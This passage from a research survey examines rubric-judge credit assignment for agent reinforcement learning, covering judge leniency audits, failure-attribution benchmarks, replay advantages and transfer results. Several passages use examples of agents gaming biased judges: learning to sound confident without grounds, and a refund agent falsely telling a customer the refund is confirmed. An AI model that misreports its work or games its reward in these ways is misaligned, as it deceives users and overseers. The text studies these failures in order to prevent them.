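A judge that makes random mistakes does less harm than its error rate suggests. Suppose it reverses 10% of its verdicts regardless of what the agent did. A step that deserves a pass on its only criterion then has an average quality of 0.9, and a step that deserves a fail has 0.1. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.8, but the better step still scores higher on average, so over many attempts training moves the agent mostly in the right direction. The errors average out only partly, because rare situations provide few attempts to average over. The median DRACO step also rests on a single verdict, so each update is very noisy.

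One-sided errors do more harm when they favor some kinds of behavior over others. Suppose the judge wrongly passes 60% of unfounded confirmations that sound certain but only 10% of those that sound hesitant. With more attempts, this difference shows up more reliably in the training signal instead of canceling out, so the agent learns to sound certain. A judge that is equally lenient toward every failure does less harm because it narrows the gap between good and bad steps without rewarding a particular way of failing.

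TRCA's fixed programs don't make random errors, but a faulty test makes the same mistake every time the situation comes up.

### DRACO's audit of a self-judging model

Gandhi and colleagues examined these errors when the agent's own model, Qwen3.6-27B, does the judging. They took the scoring calls from a training run that had used GPT-5.4 as the judge. For each training step, they sent the same prompts to the agent's model from one step earlier and compared its verdicts with GPT-5.4's. Both judges therefore scored the same attempts on the same criteria, whereas two separate training runs would have produced different agents.

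Across 60,689 verdicts on 9,590 attempts, the two judges agreed 89.4% of the time, but a judge that passed everything would have agreed with GPT-5.4 on 72.0% of the verdicts. When the two disagreed, the agent's model was usually more lenient. It passed 30.4% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 failed (4,817 of 15,840) but failed only 1.3% of those that GPT-5.4 passed (560 of 43,706).

The leniency grew during training. The false-pass rate rose from 22.1% in the first quarter of the run to 34.9% in the last, while overall agreement fell only from 90.8% to 89.0%. Agreement stayed high partly because the share of criteria that GPT-5.4 marked as failed dropped from 31.5% to 23.8%, which left fewer chances for a false pass, the more common mistake. A developer who monitored only the agreement rate would have missed most of the change.

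The agent in this run never trained on the self-judge's verdicts, so the increase can't come from learning to satisfy that judge. The remaining failures may have become harder to recognize, or the model may have become a more lenient judge as its weights changed. Gandhi and colleagues attribute the small drop in agreement to the criteria, which required finer distinctions later in training.

They consider leniency the better kind of error because wrong passes narrow the spread of rewards in a group rather than reorder the attempts. This is true if the wrong passes fall evenly on all attempts. But in the refund group above, a single wrong pass moved an attempt from joint last to joint first.

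All these figures use GPT-5.4 as the standard, but GPT-5.4 can be wrong. Some of the apparent false passes may be correct, and the audit can't detect mistakes that both models make. Gandhi and colleagues did not measure how well either judge agrees with people.

The audit also tested the agent's model on writing and merging criteria, where it did worse. It reproduced 21% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 wrote. Two judges would choose somewhat different checks, but GPT-5.4 reproduced 43% of its own criteria when it wrote them again for another attempt at the same task. When merging proposals, the agent's model kept an average of 15.3 criteria per group, compared with GPT-5.4's 6.3, and many of the extra ones were criteria that every attempt passed. More careful scoring can't make up for a missing criterion, because the judge gives no verdict on a criterion it never wrote.

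### Requiring three passes

To counter the false passes, Gandhi and colleagues had the self-judge score each attempt three times and pass a criterion only if all three calls passed it. They also let the model reason before answering.

If the three calls made independent mistakes at the rates in the audit, the rule would cut the chance of a false pass from 30.4% to 0.304³, or about 2.8%. The chance of a false fail would rise from 1.3% to about 3.8%, because any one of the three calls could cause it. But repetition helps only with mistakes that vary from call to call, and the same model reads the same attempt each time. If one call wrongly accepts the agent's statement that the refund went through, the other two probably will too.

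The audit predates this rule, so the new false-pass rate is unknown and the available evidence is indirect. Agents trained with the revised self-judge solved 81.1% of AppWorld's normal tasks, compared with 79.3% for the earlier version, and 61.0% of the challenge tasks, compared with 54.3%. The 1.8-point gain on normal tasks is smaller than the 2.2-point standard deviation across the revised judge's checkpoints, but the 6.7-point gain on challenge tasks is substantial. These results don't separate the effect of the three calls from that of the added reasoning. The revised judge cost $316 for 100 training steps, about a fifth as much as GPT-5.4, but the agent trained with GPT-5.4 as the judge solved more of the normal tasks (85.3%).

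### False credit from correct verdicts

Credit can also go wrong when every verdict is right. Suppose the refund rubric has a fifth criterion, "told the customer when the money will arrive". The agent did this in its last message, so the judge correctly passes it. But no refund was confirmed, so the promised date is worthless. In DRACO, the pass raises the third step's quality from 0 to 0.5. In the winning attempt, the credit per token becomes 1 for all three steps, the same as under plain GRPO, so the benefit of step credit is lost.

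Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this false credit propagation in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*. It happens when a criterion adds reward or penalty even though the condition that makes it relevant doesn't hold. For instance, an answer shouldn't earn much for using evidence well if its facts are wrong, and a missing medical disclaimer should count against an answer only if the answer gives medical advice.

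Their method, GEAR, arranges the criteria in a graph. Before training, a language model reads the question and its rubric and decides which criteria depend on which others. Each dependency has a retention factor, the share of credit that remains if the condition fails. The factor is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for a condition that decides whether the criterion applies at all. If the judge gives criterion i a score p_i between 0 and 1, GEAR adjusts it to

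q_i = p_i × product over conditions j of (q_j + (1 − q_j) × k_ji)

where q_j is the adjusted score of condition j and k_ji is the retention factor. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores, divided by the sum of the positive weights.

If the promised date scores 0.9 and its strong prerequisite, a confirmed refund, scores 0.1, the adjusted score is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25. An ordinary weighted sum would count the full 0.9.

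Lv and colleagues trained two small models to answer medical questions, write long texts and analyze legal cases. They compared GEAR with the ordinary sum, the same sum with the conditions written into its criteria, and "hard gating", which removes all credit when a condition fails. The scores are averages over the three benchmarks.

| How the verdicts become a reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
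|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gating | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Ordinary sum, with conditions written into the criteria | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The graph has to capture the right dependencies to improve the score. On the medical benchmark, the real graph scored 62.9, compared with 56.7 for the ordinary sum and 55.8 for a graph with randomly rearranged connections. The gain was still 5.4 to 6.3 points when Lv and colleagues used the benchmarks' own evaluation methods, so it isn't specific to one grader. More than half of the gain came from writing the condition into the criterion, which a developer can do without a graph.

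A direct measure of false credit is the average contribution of criteria that scored at least 0.5 when their conditions scored less. As a share of the maximum reward, this contribution fell from 0.0922 with the ordinary sum to 0.0032 with GEAR. But GEAR also removes credit that an answer deserves. In a smaller set of human-labeled cases, it kept 65% of the credit when the condition was met, compared with 23% for hard gating.

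This loss shows how a dependency graph can spread judging errors. If the refund was confirmed but the judge mistakenly scores that condition 0.1, the score for the promised date still falls from 0.9 to 0.25, so one wrong verdict lowers the scores of two criteria. A false pass on the condition allows credit for every criterion that depends on it. Hard gating is the most vulnerable to these errors, and Lv and colleagues suggest it did worse than the ordinary sum because it discards valid credit when the judge is unreliable.

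GEAR scores a single response as a whole, and Lv and colleagues did not test it on agents or use it to divide credit among steps. TRCA, DRACO and Dr.Credit all add up their verdicts without a dependency graph. DRACO's "not applicable" verdict partly makes up for this by removing criteria whose situation never arose, but it does not account for prerequisites. In the refund attempt, for example, the criterion about the arrival date did apply, but its prerequisite, the refund itself, was missing.

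## How to know which step deserved the credit

Gandhi and colleagues concede that DRACO's better task scores don't establish that credit reached the right steps. Adding step credit to DRACO's changing rubrics raised the success rate on AppWorld's normal tasks from 82.1% to 85.3%. The judge may have picked out the right steps, but DRACO's rule also stops longer steps from getting more of the credit, and that change alone could account for some of the 3.2-point gain. Training another agent with the judge's citations shuffled among the steps would show how much.

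Checking credit assignment directly requires independent evidence of which steps mattered. Most efforts to get this evidence come from research on failure attribution, the task of identifying the step or agent responsible for a failure. Researchers have asked people to label steps, planted errors at known steps, and replayed single decisions to see what changes. These methods define responsibility differently, so they can identify different steps as responsible in the same trajectory.

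### Labels from people

Who&When, the first benchmark for failure attribution, contains 184 failed trajectories from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together to answer a question. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts named the agent and the step responsible for each failure. They spent 84 hours on this and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, which they then settled by discussion.

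The step responsible for a failure, called the decisive error, is the earliest mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. The experts worked from logs, so they had to imagine how the corrected attempt would have gone. Under the formal definition, all the actions after the corrected step become correct as well. Taken literally, this makes the first mistake decisive in any task the agents could have solved, even if it did no harm. In practice, the experts looked for the most severe mistakes, and Zhang, Yin and colleagues admit that severity can be subjective.

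*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restates the definition as a test that a program can run. The program keeps the history before the step, replaces the action with a correct one and lets the system finish the task by itself. If the system succeeds, the step was decisive.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead look for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 labeled failures. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, misses the error, the blame falls on the checker, because the attempt could still have recovered until then. Applying this definition requires knowing what each agent was supposed to do. It is also hard to apply to language models because they act partly at random. Failure is rarely certain before the end, so someone has to decide how unlikely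 success must be to count as impossible.

TraceElephant also records what each agent read, whereas Who&When logs only what the agents wrote. Chen, Wang and colleagues estimate that a developer could not reliably find the cause of at least 21% of Who&When's failures from such logs.

Neither benchmark grades the remaining steps. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains human labels for all 8,509 steps in 1,000 trajectories. A step gets +1 if it was correct and helped, 0 if it was neutral or exploratory, and −1 if it was wrong or harmful. Once an agent makes an error, every later step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. Two people labeled each trajectory and agreed on 89.1% of the steps.

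The annotators could see labels suggested by three language models, which may have influenced them. A separate group labeled 100 of the trajectories without the suggestions and matched the original labels on 84.06% of the steps. Fan and colleagues conclude that the suggestions mostly made the work easier. Some influence is still possible, but the annotators didn't just copy the models, whose suggestions matched the final labels on only 66.9% to 72.1% of the steps.

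Fan and colleagues then tested 20 models as judges. The best, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview with reasoning turned on, matched 81.6% of the human labels. They examined the mistakes of two models, one leading commercial and one leading open, and found that both leaned toward positive labels. Neutral steps were the hardest to label, and the judges often marked them as correct. DRACO's audit found similar leniency, but it compared one model with another rather than with human labels. A credit rule that relied on such a judge would reinforce steps that contributed nothing.

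### Planted errors

Labeling failures by hand is slow, so other benchmarks create failures with a known cause. *Who&When Pro* (2026) replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, then makes the agent commit an error by adding an instruction to its prompt for that step only. The agent then continues as usual. The benchmark keeps only the runs that then fail, which leaves 12,326 trajectories. *AgenTracer* plants errors too, and also labels failures by replaying them with changes.

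These labels are correct only if the planted error caused the failure, which a single failed run can't prove. Suppose an agent succeeds 70% of the time from the chosen step. Even if the planted error is harmless, the continued run will fail 30% of the time, and the benchmark will then keep that run and label the error as the cause. How often this happens depends on how reliable the agents are and how serious the planted errors are.

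Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier that scores the words of each step separately, so it can't compare a claim with anything that happened earlier. It still found the labeled step in all 311 Who&When Pro trajectories from one agent system, ALFAgent, and in 95.2% of 3,276 trajectories from another. GPT-4.1, which read the whole trajectory, found 58.8% of the errors in the ALFAgent trajectories.

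An even simpler shortcut could find the planted error in ALFAgent's trajectories. The agent recorded no reasoning after the error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning gave the right answer in 310 of 311 cases. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%, but they had learned to depend on where the reasoning stopped, and their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when new reasoning appeared after the error.

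None of this makes the labels wrong. Xu and Gao acknowledge that the text of a planted error may make the mistake plain enough for a careful reader to see. But a method that does well on planted errors may do much worse on errors that agents make on their own. AFTraj, another benchmark, contains both kinds. A classifier that read one turn at a time found 65.7% of the planted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%, although both found 50.3% overall. The tasks may explain some of the classifier's gap, since every coding failure in the test was planted. Among the 68 failures on agentic tasks, the gap shrank from 45.7 points to 12.5, which could be chance.

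Aegis, which tests how well models identify the faulty agents in a conversation, also shows how a scoring rule can hide differences in performance. Blaming every agent scores 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, about the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When only the exact set of faulty agents counts, blaming every agent scores 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scores 20.7%. Aegis labels agents rather than steps, so it can't show whether a credit rule found the right step.

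### Replaying a decision

With replay, researchers can measure how much better or worse an action did than the agent's usual choice from the same history. The advantage of action a after history h is

A(h, a) = E[R | h, a] − E[R | h]

where R is the outcome reward and E is the average over many continuations by the same agent. The first term fixes the action, while the second averages over the actions the agent might have taken.

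For the refund agent, h could be everything up to just before it reads the rules. The agent produces four alternative readings, and a program continues each one to the end four times. Suppose the careless reading never succeeds, while the other three succeed in 3, 3 and 2 of their four runs. The careless reading's estimated advantage is then 0 − (0.75 + 0.75 + 0.5) / 3 = −0.67.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, use this method to assign credit to messages in teams of language-model agents. They argue against the common shortcut of deleting an agent's message and seeing how the result changes. Later agents then read a blank where they would normally find a message, which is an unfamiliar input for them. The change therefore measures the value of having any message there, not whether this one was better than the usual alternatives. This bias shifts the estimated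 value of every alternative at a step by the same amount, so it preserves their order but distorts comparisons between steps, and more runs don't reduce it.

DRACO's prompt asks the judge for steps that would have changed the verdict if "removed or altered", but removing a step and altering it can have different effects. Without its lookup, the refund agent would have no order to refund, so the lookup would seem essential. But replacing it with a different lookup the agent might have made might change nothing, because the agent nearly always finds the order.

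Replay gives unbiased credit only if the program can restore everything that affects what happens next, including tool results and stored memory. When something random can't be restored, such as a simulated customer's next reply, the program can draw a new one, which adds noise. A refund that a real shop has paid out is harder to reverse. Chen, Sun and colleagues offer no guarantee if the outcome depends on something the record can't restore.

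The estimates are also noisy. With four alternatives run four times each and a success rate of about 50%, the formula gives each advantage a standard deviation of about 0.29, so only large effects would stand out. The rankings can still be useful. In a two-agent team, estimates from four runs per alternative had a rank correlation of 0.69 with a separate set of 16 runs, close to the 0.73 between two sets of 16. A model trained to predict the value of each message reached a correlation of only 0.29.

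Ranking the alternatives at a step was harder in longer chains. Chen, Sun and colleagues split the runs for a team's first decision in half and compared how each half ranked the alternatives. The correlation was 0.64 for a two-agent chain but 0.01 for a ten-agent chain, mainly because the first agent's choice of message made almost no difference to the final answer. Many steps in a long agent task may be like this. Replay can't rank the alternatives at such a step, but there is also little credit to assign.

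Replayed credit also worked well in training. A two-agent team trained on it solved 82.8% of the problems in MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, compared with 74.5% for the stronger of two baselines, which gave every message in an attempt the same credit. These teams had no outside environment to restore, and a program could check their answers. On a task without a checker, a judge would have to score every ending. Chen, Sun and colleagues note that this would add variance. A judge that favors confident messages would also add a bias that more runs can't remove.

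### One failure, several culprits

Suppose the refund system has a second agent that checks each decision against the rules. The table describes a failed attempt. The success rates are invented, and each one is the share of replays from that point that would end well.

| Step | Success rate before | Success rate after | Replay advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent finds the right order but notes the wrong date, which no later step uses | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
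| 2. The agent misses a clause in the rules | 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| 3. The checker approves the refund | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 4. The agent tells the customer that the refund is confirmed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The different approaches assign blame as follows.

| Approach | Steps it blames |
|---|---|
| Who&When's definition, taken literally | 1 |
| Planted error, if a researcher had planted the misreading | 2 |
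| TraceElephant | 3 |
| AgentProcessBench | 2, 3 and 4, and possibly 1 for the wrong date |
| Replay | Mostly 3, partly 2 |

A single rerun under ReCast's definition would probably attribute the failure to step 1. If the program corrects the date and lets the system continue, the system has an 80% chance of success, because the agent usually reads the rules properly. But it would have the same chance if the wrong date were left in. The replay formula avoids this misattribution by subtracting the usual success rate.

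TraceElephant and replay both assign the most blame to the checker here, but they agree only because the checker had a good chance of catching the mistake. If the success rate after the misreading were 0.10 instead of 0.50, replay would give the misreading −0.70 and the approval only −0.10, while TraceElephant would still blame the approval.

### When experts disagree

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) argues that a failure often has several defensible causes. One expert may expect an agent to search the web first, while another considers it just as reasonable to start by writing code, so they blame different steps. For the paper's benchmark, MP-Bench, three experts independently reviewed 289 trajectories. Of the steps that at least one expert blamed, 16.2% were blamed by all three and 56.1% by only one.

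Disagreement among experts about which step to blame is a serious problem for accuracy scores that accept only one answer. In the original Who&When experiments, the best method found the labeled step in only 14.2% of failures, but some of its "wrong" answers may have been steps that another expert would have chosen. MP-Bench instead ranks the steps by how many experts blamed them and scores how closely a model's ranking matches. On trajectories from a hand-built system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 out of 1, compared with 0.13 for a random ranking.

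In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made language models look worse at attribution than they are. This is plausible, but a ranking score can't be compared directly with an accuracy score. The team also deliberately gave its experts no guiding perspective, so some of the disagreement may reflect different ideas of what counts as causing a failure. TraceElephant's annotators had a definition, and their agreement on steps before discussing their labels was 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two benchmarks measured agreement differently, but a shared definition probably helps.

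Some failures aren't caused by any of the agent's steps. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) examined 100 attempts that had each failed at least one rubric criterion, and excluded 12 because the agent's behavior hadn't caused the failure. *Verifying the Verifiers* lists ambiguous instructions, unreliable tests and broken environments among the possible causes, and warns that training on such failures as if they were agent errors adds noise. DRACO's judge must cite at least one step for every failed criterion, so it can blame steps that didn't cause the failure. With replay, a task that nobody can complete would have a success rate of zero at every step, so no step would be blamed.

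### Blame for debugging, credit for training

TraceElephant's definition helps a developer who wants to repair a system because it identifies the component that failed at its job, such as a checker that needs better instructions. A ranking like MP-Bench's gives the developer several places to look. But if training used TraceElephant's label as credit, it would penalize only the checker in the refund example, even though the misreading also lowered the chance of success.

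The replay advantage is a better fit for training. Reinforcement learning makes an action more or less likely in the situation where the agent took it, so the action should be compared with the agent's other options in that situation. Training doesn't require identifying a single step as the cause of failure, because every step gets its own advantage. The correct advantage also depends on what the system can do. If the checker learned to catch every misreading, the misreading would no longer reduce the chance of success, and its advantage would rise to zero.

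AgentProcessBench's rule for dependent errors is less suited to training because an agent that responds sensibly to wrong information from an earlier step still gets −1, even if it had no better option. The rule can help in choosing among finished attempts. When Fan and colleagues used a strong judge to pick the best of eight attempts, applying the rule raised accuracy from 50.9% to 64.2%, but a weaker judge did slightly better without it.

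However, replay can't detect bad behavior that the outcome reward ignores. In the refund example, step 4 gets zero because the attempt could no longer succeed, even though the agent shouldn't send unfounded confirmations. Replay would also miss the τ-bench agent's failure to get the customer's confirmation, because that agent still earns the full reward. A human label or a well-written criterion could catch both errors. A rubric method could therefore pass a check against human labels and fail one against replay, or the reverse.

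### Credit within successful attempts

Most of the available labels cover only failures. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) uses only failed runs with one decisive step each, drawn from Who&When, TraceElephant and Correct-Error, a collection of 2,226 trajectories. *CatchBench* (2026) describes AgentErrorBench, a collection of 200 expert-labeled failures from ALFWorld, WebShop and GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants. AgentErrorBench covers two of the environments common in rubric research.

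A credit rule must also divide credit among the steps of a successful attempt, because that determines which habits are reinforced. Suppose the checker in the refund example catches the misreading, and the attempt succeeds. The misreading still gets −0.30 because it lowered the chance of success, and the checker gets +0.50. The total is +0.20, the difference between certain success and the 80% chance at the start. If the attempt scores above its group's average, neither GRPO nor DRACO can give the misreading negative credit. A benchmark of only failures would not reveal this difference between the credit rules.

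AgentProcessBench labels the steps in 472 successful trajectories as well as in failed ones. Depending on the type of task, 3.8% to 14.0% of the steps in successes were wrong or harmful, while 25.5% to 64.3% of the steps in failures were correct and useful. Researchers can use these labels to check whether a credit-assignment rule favors good steps over bad ones in both kinds of attempt. But a routine lookup and catching a serious mistake both get +1, so the labels can't show whether the rule gave each step the right amount of credit. Replay can estimate those amounts for both successes and failures if someone can restore the environment and score the outcomes.

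## Whether agents trained with rubric credit do better in new environments

The TRCA, DRACO and Dr.Credit papers all test their agents on tasks unlike those used in training. These tests evaluate the trained agent rather than the credit rule, because only the model's weights carry over from training. When DRACO's agent serves a bank customer, for example, no rubric judge reads the attempt and no formula divides credit among the steps.

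The scores can still show whether step credit produced a better agent if that agent is compared with one trained the same way without step credit, rather than with the untrained model.

### New questions, same tools

Dr.Credit compares its method with a well-matched GRPO baseline, which used the same starting model, training questions, reward for the final report and number of training steps. DeepRubric supplied the training questions, and the other three benchmarks come from elsewhere.

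| Benchmark | Questions | GRPO | Dr.Credit | Gain from step credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRubric, held-out questions | 128 | 67.4 | 70.6 | 3.2 |
| ResearchQA | 776 | 75.4 | 79.8 | 4.4 |
| DeepResearchBench | 100 | 43.2 | 46.1 | 2.9 |
| ResearchRubrics | 101 | 46.8 | 50.3 | 3.5 |

The gain from rubric credit is about as large on the outside benchmarks as on DeepRubric. It is larger relative to the gain from GRPO alone, which raised the starting model's score by 8.1 points on DeepRubric but by only 2.9 to 6.2 points on the other benchmarks.

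Language models graded all these reports, so some of the gain could reflect the graders' biases. Quirks of the Qwen model that judged reports in training probably don't explain the gain, because DeepSeek and Gemini models graded the outside benchmarks. The GRPO agent also trained on the Qwen judge's scores for its reports, so training rewarded both agents for writing reports that a language model rates highly. A bias that all these models share could still favor one agent over the other.

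*Dr.Credit* doesn't report how much these scores vary across training runs, and each agent made only one attempt per question. Three other versions of the method offer some reassurance, because they all beat GRPO on every outside benchmark, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. One credited only page visits, another left out the credit for snippets, and a third passed credit back to earlier turns. But all three were compared with the same GRPO baseline, so if that baseline scored low by chance, all of their gains would be overstated.

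A program scores TRCA's search agents by checking whether each answer exactly matches an accepted one, so the scores don't depend on a grader's taste. Zhang and colleagues trained the agents on two question sets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and tested them on five more. The closest baseline is GiGPO, which also compares steps taken in similar situations but has no rubric rewards. With a 3B model (3 billion parameters), TRCA's average lead over GiGPO was about 4 points on the two training sets and 3 on the other five. With a 7B model, the lead was 1.1 points on the training sets and 1.3 on the others.

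TRCA had the best average over all seven datasets with both models. With the 7B model, however, it scored 48.2% on PopQA, behind ZeroSearch at 51.5%, and 20.9% on MuSiQue, behind StepSearch at 22.6%. Those two methods differ from TRCA in more than how they assign credit, so the losses are weak evidence about its credit rule. GiGPO is a closer comparison, but it is not quite TRCA without rubrics, because TRCA also defines similar situations more loosely. Performance fell when Zhang and colleagues removed either of the two rubric rewards, but they did not report results with both removed.

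DM-PRM, a simpler method related to the rubric methods, produces a larger gain. In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a ready-made model answer one yes-or-no question about each step: did it make progress toward completing the task? For ALFWorld, the question also lists what counts as progress and what doesn't, so it works like a rubric with one criterion. DM-PRM turns the probability of a "yes" into step credit and adds it to the ordinary advantage.

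In ALFWorld, DM-PRM raised GRPO's success rate from 66.3% to 90.0% in familiar rooms and from 63.7% to 92.9% in unfamiliar ones, averaged over three training runs for each method. The agent had learned to look in new places, which is useful in any room, while the GRPO agent kept returning to places it had already searched. When Fan and colleagues added the same credit to GiGPO, which already distinguishes between steps, the gains were much smaller, at 4.9 points in familiar rooms and 6.9 in unfamiliar ones.

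In all these tests, the agent faced new questions or rooms but used the same tools as before. Dr.Credit's agent, for example, used the same search and page-reading tools on all four benchmarks.

### New apps and a different job

Gandhi and colleagues tested DRACO on a larger change in environment. They trained it on 90 AppWorld tasks, then tested it on 168 tasks with familiar apps, 417 with unseen apps, and 97 customer-service tasks from a banking version of τ-bench. They also trained agents without step credit, without new rubrics for each group of attempts, or without either.

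The table gives success rates in percent. The third column of scores counts only tasks that the agent solved in all three attempts. The figure after ± is the standard deviation across the last three checkpoints (saved copies of the model) for trained agents, and across three test runs for the untrained agent.

| Training | Familiar apps | Unseen apps | Unseen apps, 3 out of 3 | τ-bench banking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
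| None | 69.4 | 49.7 ± 1.2 | 31.7 | 15.8 ± 2.1 |
| True outcome, uniform credit | 80.0 | 59.9 ± 1.2 | 40.4 ± 2.4 | 17.6 ± 0.9 |
| Fixed rubric, uniform credit | 81.1 | 60.5 ± 1.0 | 45.6 ± 0.5 | 19.4 ± 2.2 |
| Fixed rubric, step credit | 81.9 | 59.4 ± 0.7 | 41.9 ± 1.0 | 18.7 ± 1.5 |
| New rubrics, uniform credit | 82.1 | 59.3 ± 1.0 | 42.5 ± 1.4 | 19.7 ± 0.5 |
| New rubrics, step credit (full DRACO) | 85.3 | 61.5 ± 1.0 | 43.9 ± 1.6 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
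| Full DRACO, agent's own model as judge | 81.1 | 61.0 ± 0.6 | 36.9 ± 1.5 | 21.1 ± 1.4 |

On familiar apps, full DRACO beats the fixed rubric with uniform credit by 4.2 points. On unseen apps it leads by only 1.0 point, and it trails by 1.7 points when the agent has to succeed in all three attempts. On τ-bench it leads by 1.0 point, or about one task.

That comparison changes both the rubric and the credit rule. When both agents are trained with the new rubrics, step credit alone adds 3.2 points on familiar apps, 2.2 on unseen apps and 0.7 on τ-bench. On unseen apps, the new rubrics lower the share of tasks solved in all three attempts by 3.1 points, and step credit recovers 1.4 of them, so the loss of reliability there comes from the rubrics. Most of DRACO's criteria apply to only one training task each, and training on them may teach the agent less about unfamiliar apps than training on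 a general rubric does.

Harder tasks don't seem to explain the smaller lead on unseen apps. On familiar apps, full DRACO led the fixed rubric with uniform credit by 2.0 points on easy tasks, 7.4 on medium ones and 3.9 on hard ones. With those same leads, the mix of tasks in the unseen-app set would have produced an overall lead of about 4.8 points, but the actual lead was 1.0. This assumes that AppWorld's difficulty labels mean the same thing in both sets.

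With the fixed rubric, step credit lowered scores outside the familiar apps, by 1.1 points on unseen apps, 3.7 at three out of three, and 0.7 on τ-bench. Gandhi and colleagues argue that step credit needs criteria specific enough to point to particular steps. That may explain why step credit didn't help, but it doesn't explain why scores fell. By the last quarter of training, the rule couldn't use the verdicts to distinguish good steps from bad ones in 91.9% of attempts, so blaming the wrong steps can't have had much effect by then. In some of those attempts, however, the rule still gave every step the same total credit regardless of its length, which could have changed what the agent learned.

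The loss could also be chance. The three checkpoints behind each score came from a single training run and were only five training steps apart, so their spread doesn't show how much scores vary between runs, which Gandhi and colleagues did not measure. As a rough comparison, TRCA's ALFWorld score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across three training runs with a small model. DRACO's model and tasks are different, but variation of that size could hide or produce a 2.2-point gain from step credit.

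Most of the improvement on unseen apps didn't require step credit or new rubrics. Full DRACO gained 11.8 points there over the untrained model, and the fixed rubric with uniform credit gained 10.8. On τ-bench, the gains were 4.6 and 3.6 points. Gandhi and colleagues trained a second model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, with full DRACO. Its success rate rose from 17.3% to 34.0% on unseen apps but only from 3.4% to 4.0% on τ-bench. They don't report results for that model trained without step credit, so we can't tell how much step credit contributed to its gains.

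The self-judged agent's results are the clearest sign that a transfer score is a poor measure of credit quality. Its judge was more lenient than GPT-5.4 and missed most of the criteria that GPT-5.4 wrote, yet the agent had the highest score on τ-bench, so a developer who used τ-bench to choose a judge would pick the weaker one. The self-judged agent also solved 11.7% of the τ-bench tasks in all three attempts, compared with 8.6% for the agent judged by GPT-5.4. On unseen apps, the self-judged agent scored lower, at 36.9% compared with 43.9%.

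### Other influences on transfer

The environment an agent trains in also affects how well it does elsewhere. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), a study from Meta, compared training environments and found that performance in other domains correlated strongly with both how much information the agent has to process at each step and how much planning the tasks require. Realism mattered less. For example, agents trained on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, did better in a simulated science lab than agents trained on ALFWorld's more realistic household chores.

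This makes it risky to compare transfer between methods. Dr.Credit kept its advantage on outside benchmarks better than DRACO did, but it trained on thousands of research questions and kept the same tools, while DRACO trained on 90 tasks and moved to new apps. Either difference could matter more than the credit rule. Baseline scores also vary between papers. With the same 1.5B model, plain GRPO scored 77.9% on ALFWorld in the TRCA comparison and 66.3% in familiar rooms in the DM-PRM comparison.

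A more detailed reward can also improve performance on the training task but reduce it elsewhere. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained agents on TravelPlanner, a task of producing itineraries that meet a list of constraints. The most detailed reward gave partial credit for each constraint, a second gave credit only when the plan met a whole category of constraints, and the sparsest gave credit only for a fully correct plan. A fourth, staged reward began with partial credit and ended by rewarding only fully correct plans. They then gave the agents a Wikipedia search tool and tested them on seven sets of factual questions.

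| Reward for the 7B model | TravelPlanner success | Average on outside questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 19.7 | 41.9 |
| Partial credit for each constraint | 62.8 | 36.7 |
| Whole categories of constraints | 58.9 | 42.9 |
| Full success only | 60.9 | 38.7 |
| Staged, from partial credit to success only | 57.0 | 41.1 |

The reward that worked best on TravelPlanner left the agent worse at outside questions than it had been before reinforcement learning. The same reversal appeared with the 1.5B model, where the staged reward was best on TravelPlanner and worst elsewhere, but not with the 3B model, where the staged reward was best on both. These results show that developers can't rely on the ranking of rewards on the training benchmark to hold elsewhere, but they don't show that step credit has this effect, because Wu and colleagues scored whole attempts without dividing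 credit among steps.

### Retraining with the same rule

To test whether the credit rule carries over to the new environment, a researcher would have to retrain the agent there, using the same procedure for writing and applying rubrics, and compare it with an agent retrained there without step credit. If the rule carries over, the agent trained with step credit should do better there too.

TRCA comes closest to testing this. Zhang and colleagues used one prompt to write the tests for ALFWorld, WebShop and search, and trained separate agents in each. They compared values of λ, the setting that balances TRCA's two rubric rewards, on ALFWorld and used 0.8 in all three environments. The table shows success rates for ALFWorld and WebShop, averaged over three training runs, and the average score on the seven question sets for search.

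| Environment | Model | GiGPO | TRCA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 1.5B | 86.7 | 92.0 | 5.3 |
| ALFWorld | 7B | 90.8 | 94.5 | 3.7 |
| WebShop | 1.5B | 65.0 | 78.4 | 13.4 |
| WebShop | 7B | 72.8 | 83.8 | 11.0 |
| Search | 3B | 42.1 | 45.4 | 3.3 |
| Search | 7B | 47.2 | 48.4 | 1.2 |

TRCA came out ahead every time, which is good evidence that its general approach works in more than one kind of environment. But the researchers knew all three environments while developing the method, and each one needed its own adapter. The results don't show how TRCA would do in an environment its designers hadn't seen, with an adapter written by someone else.

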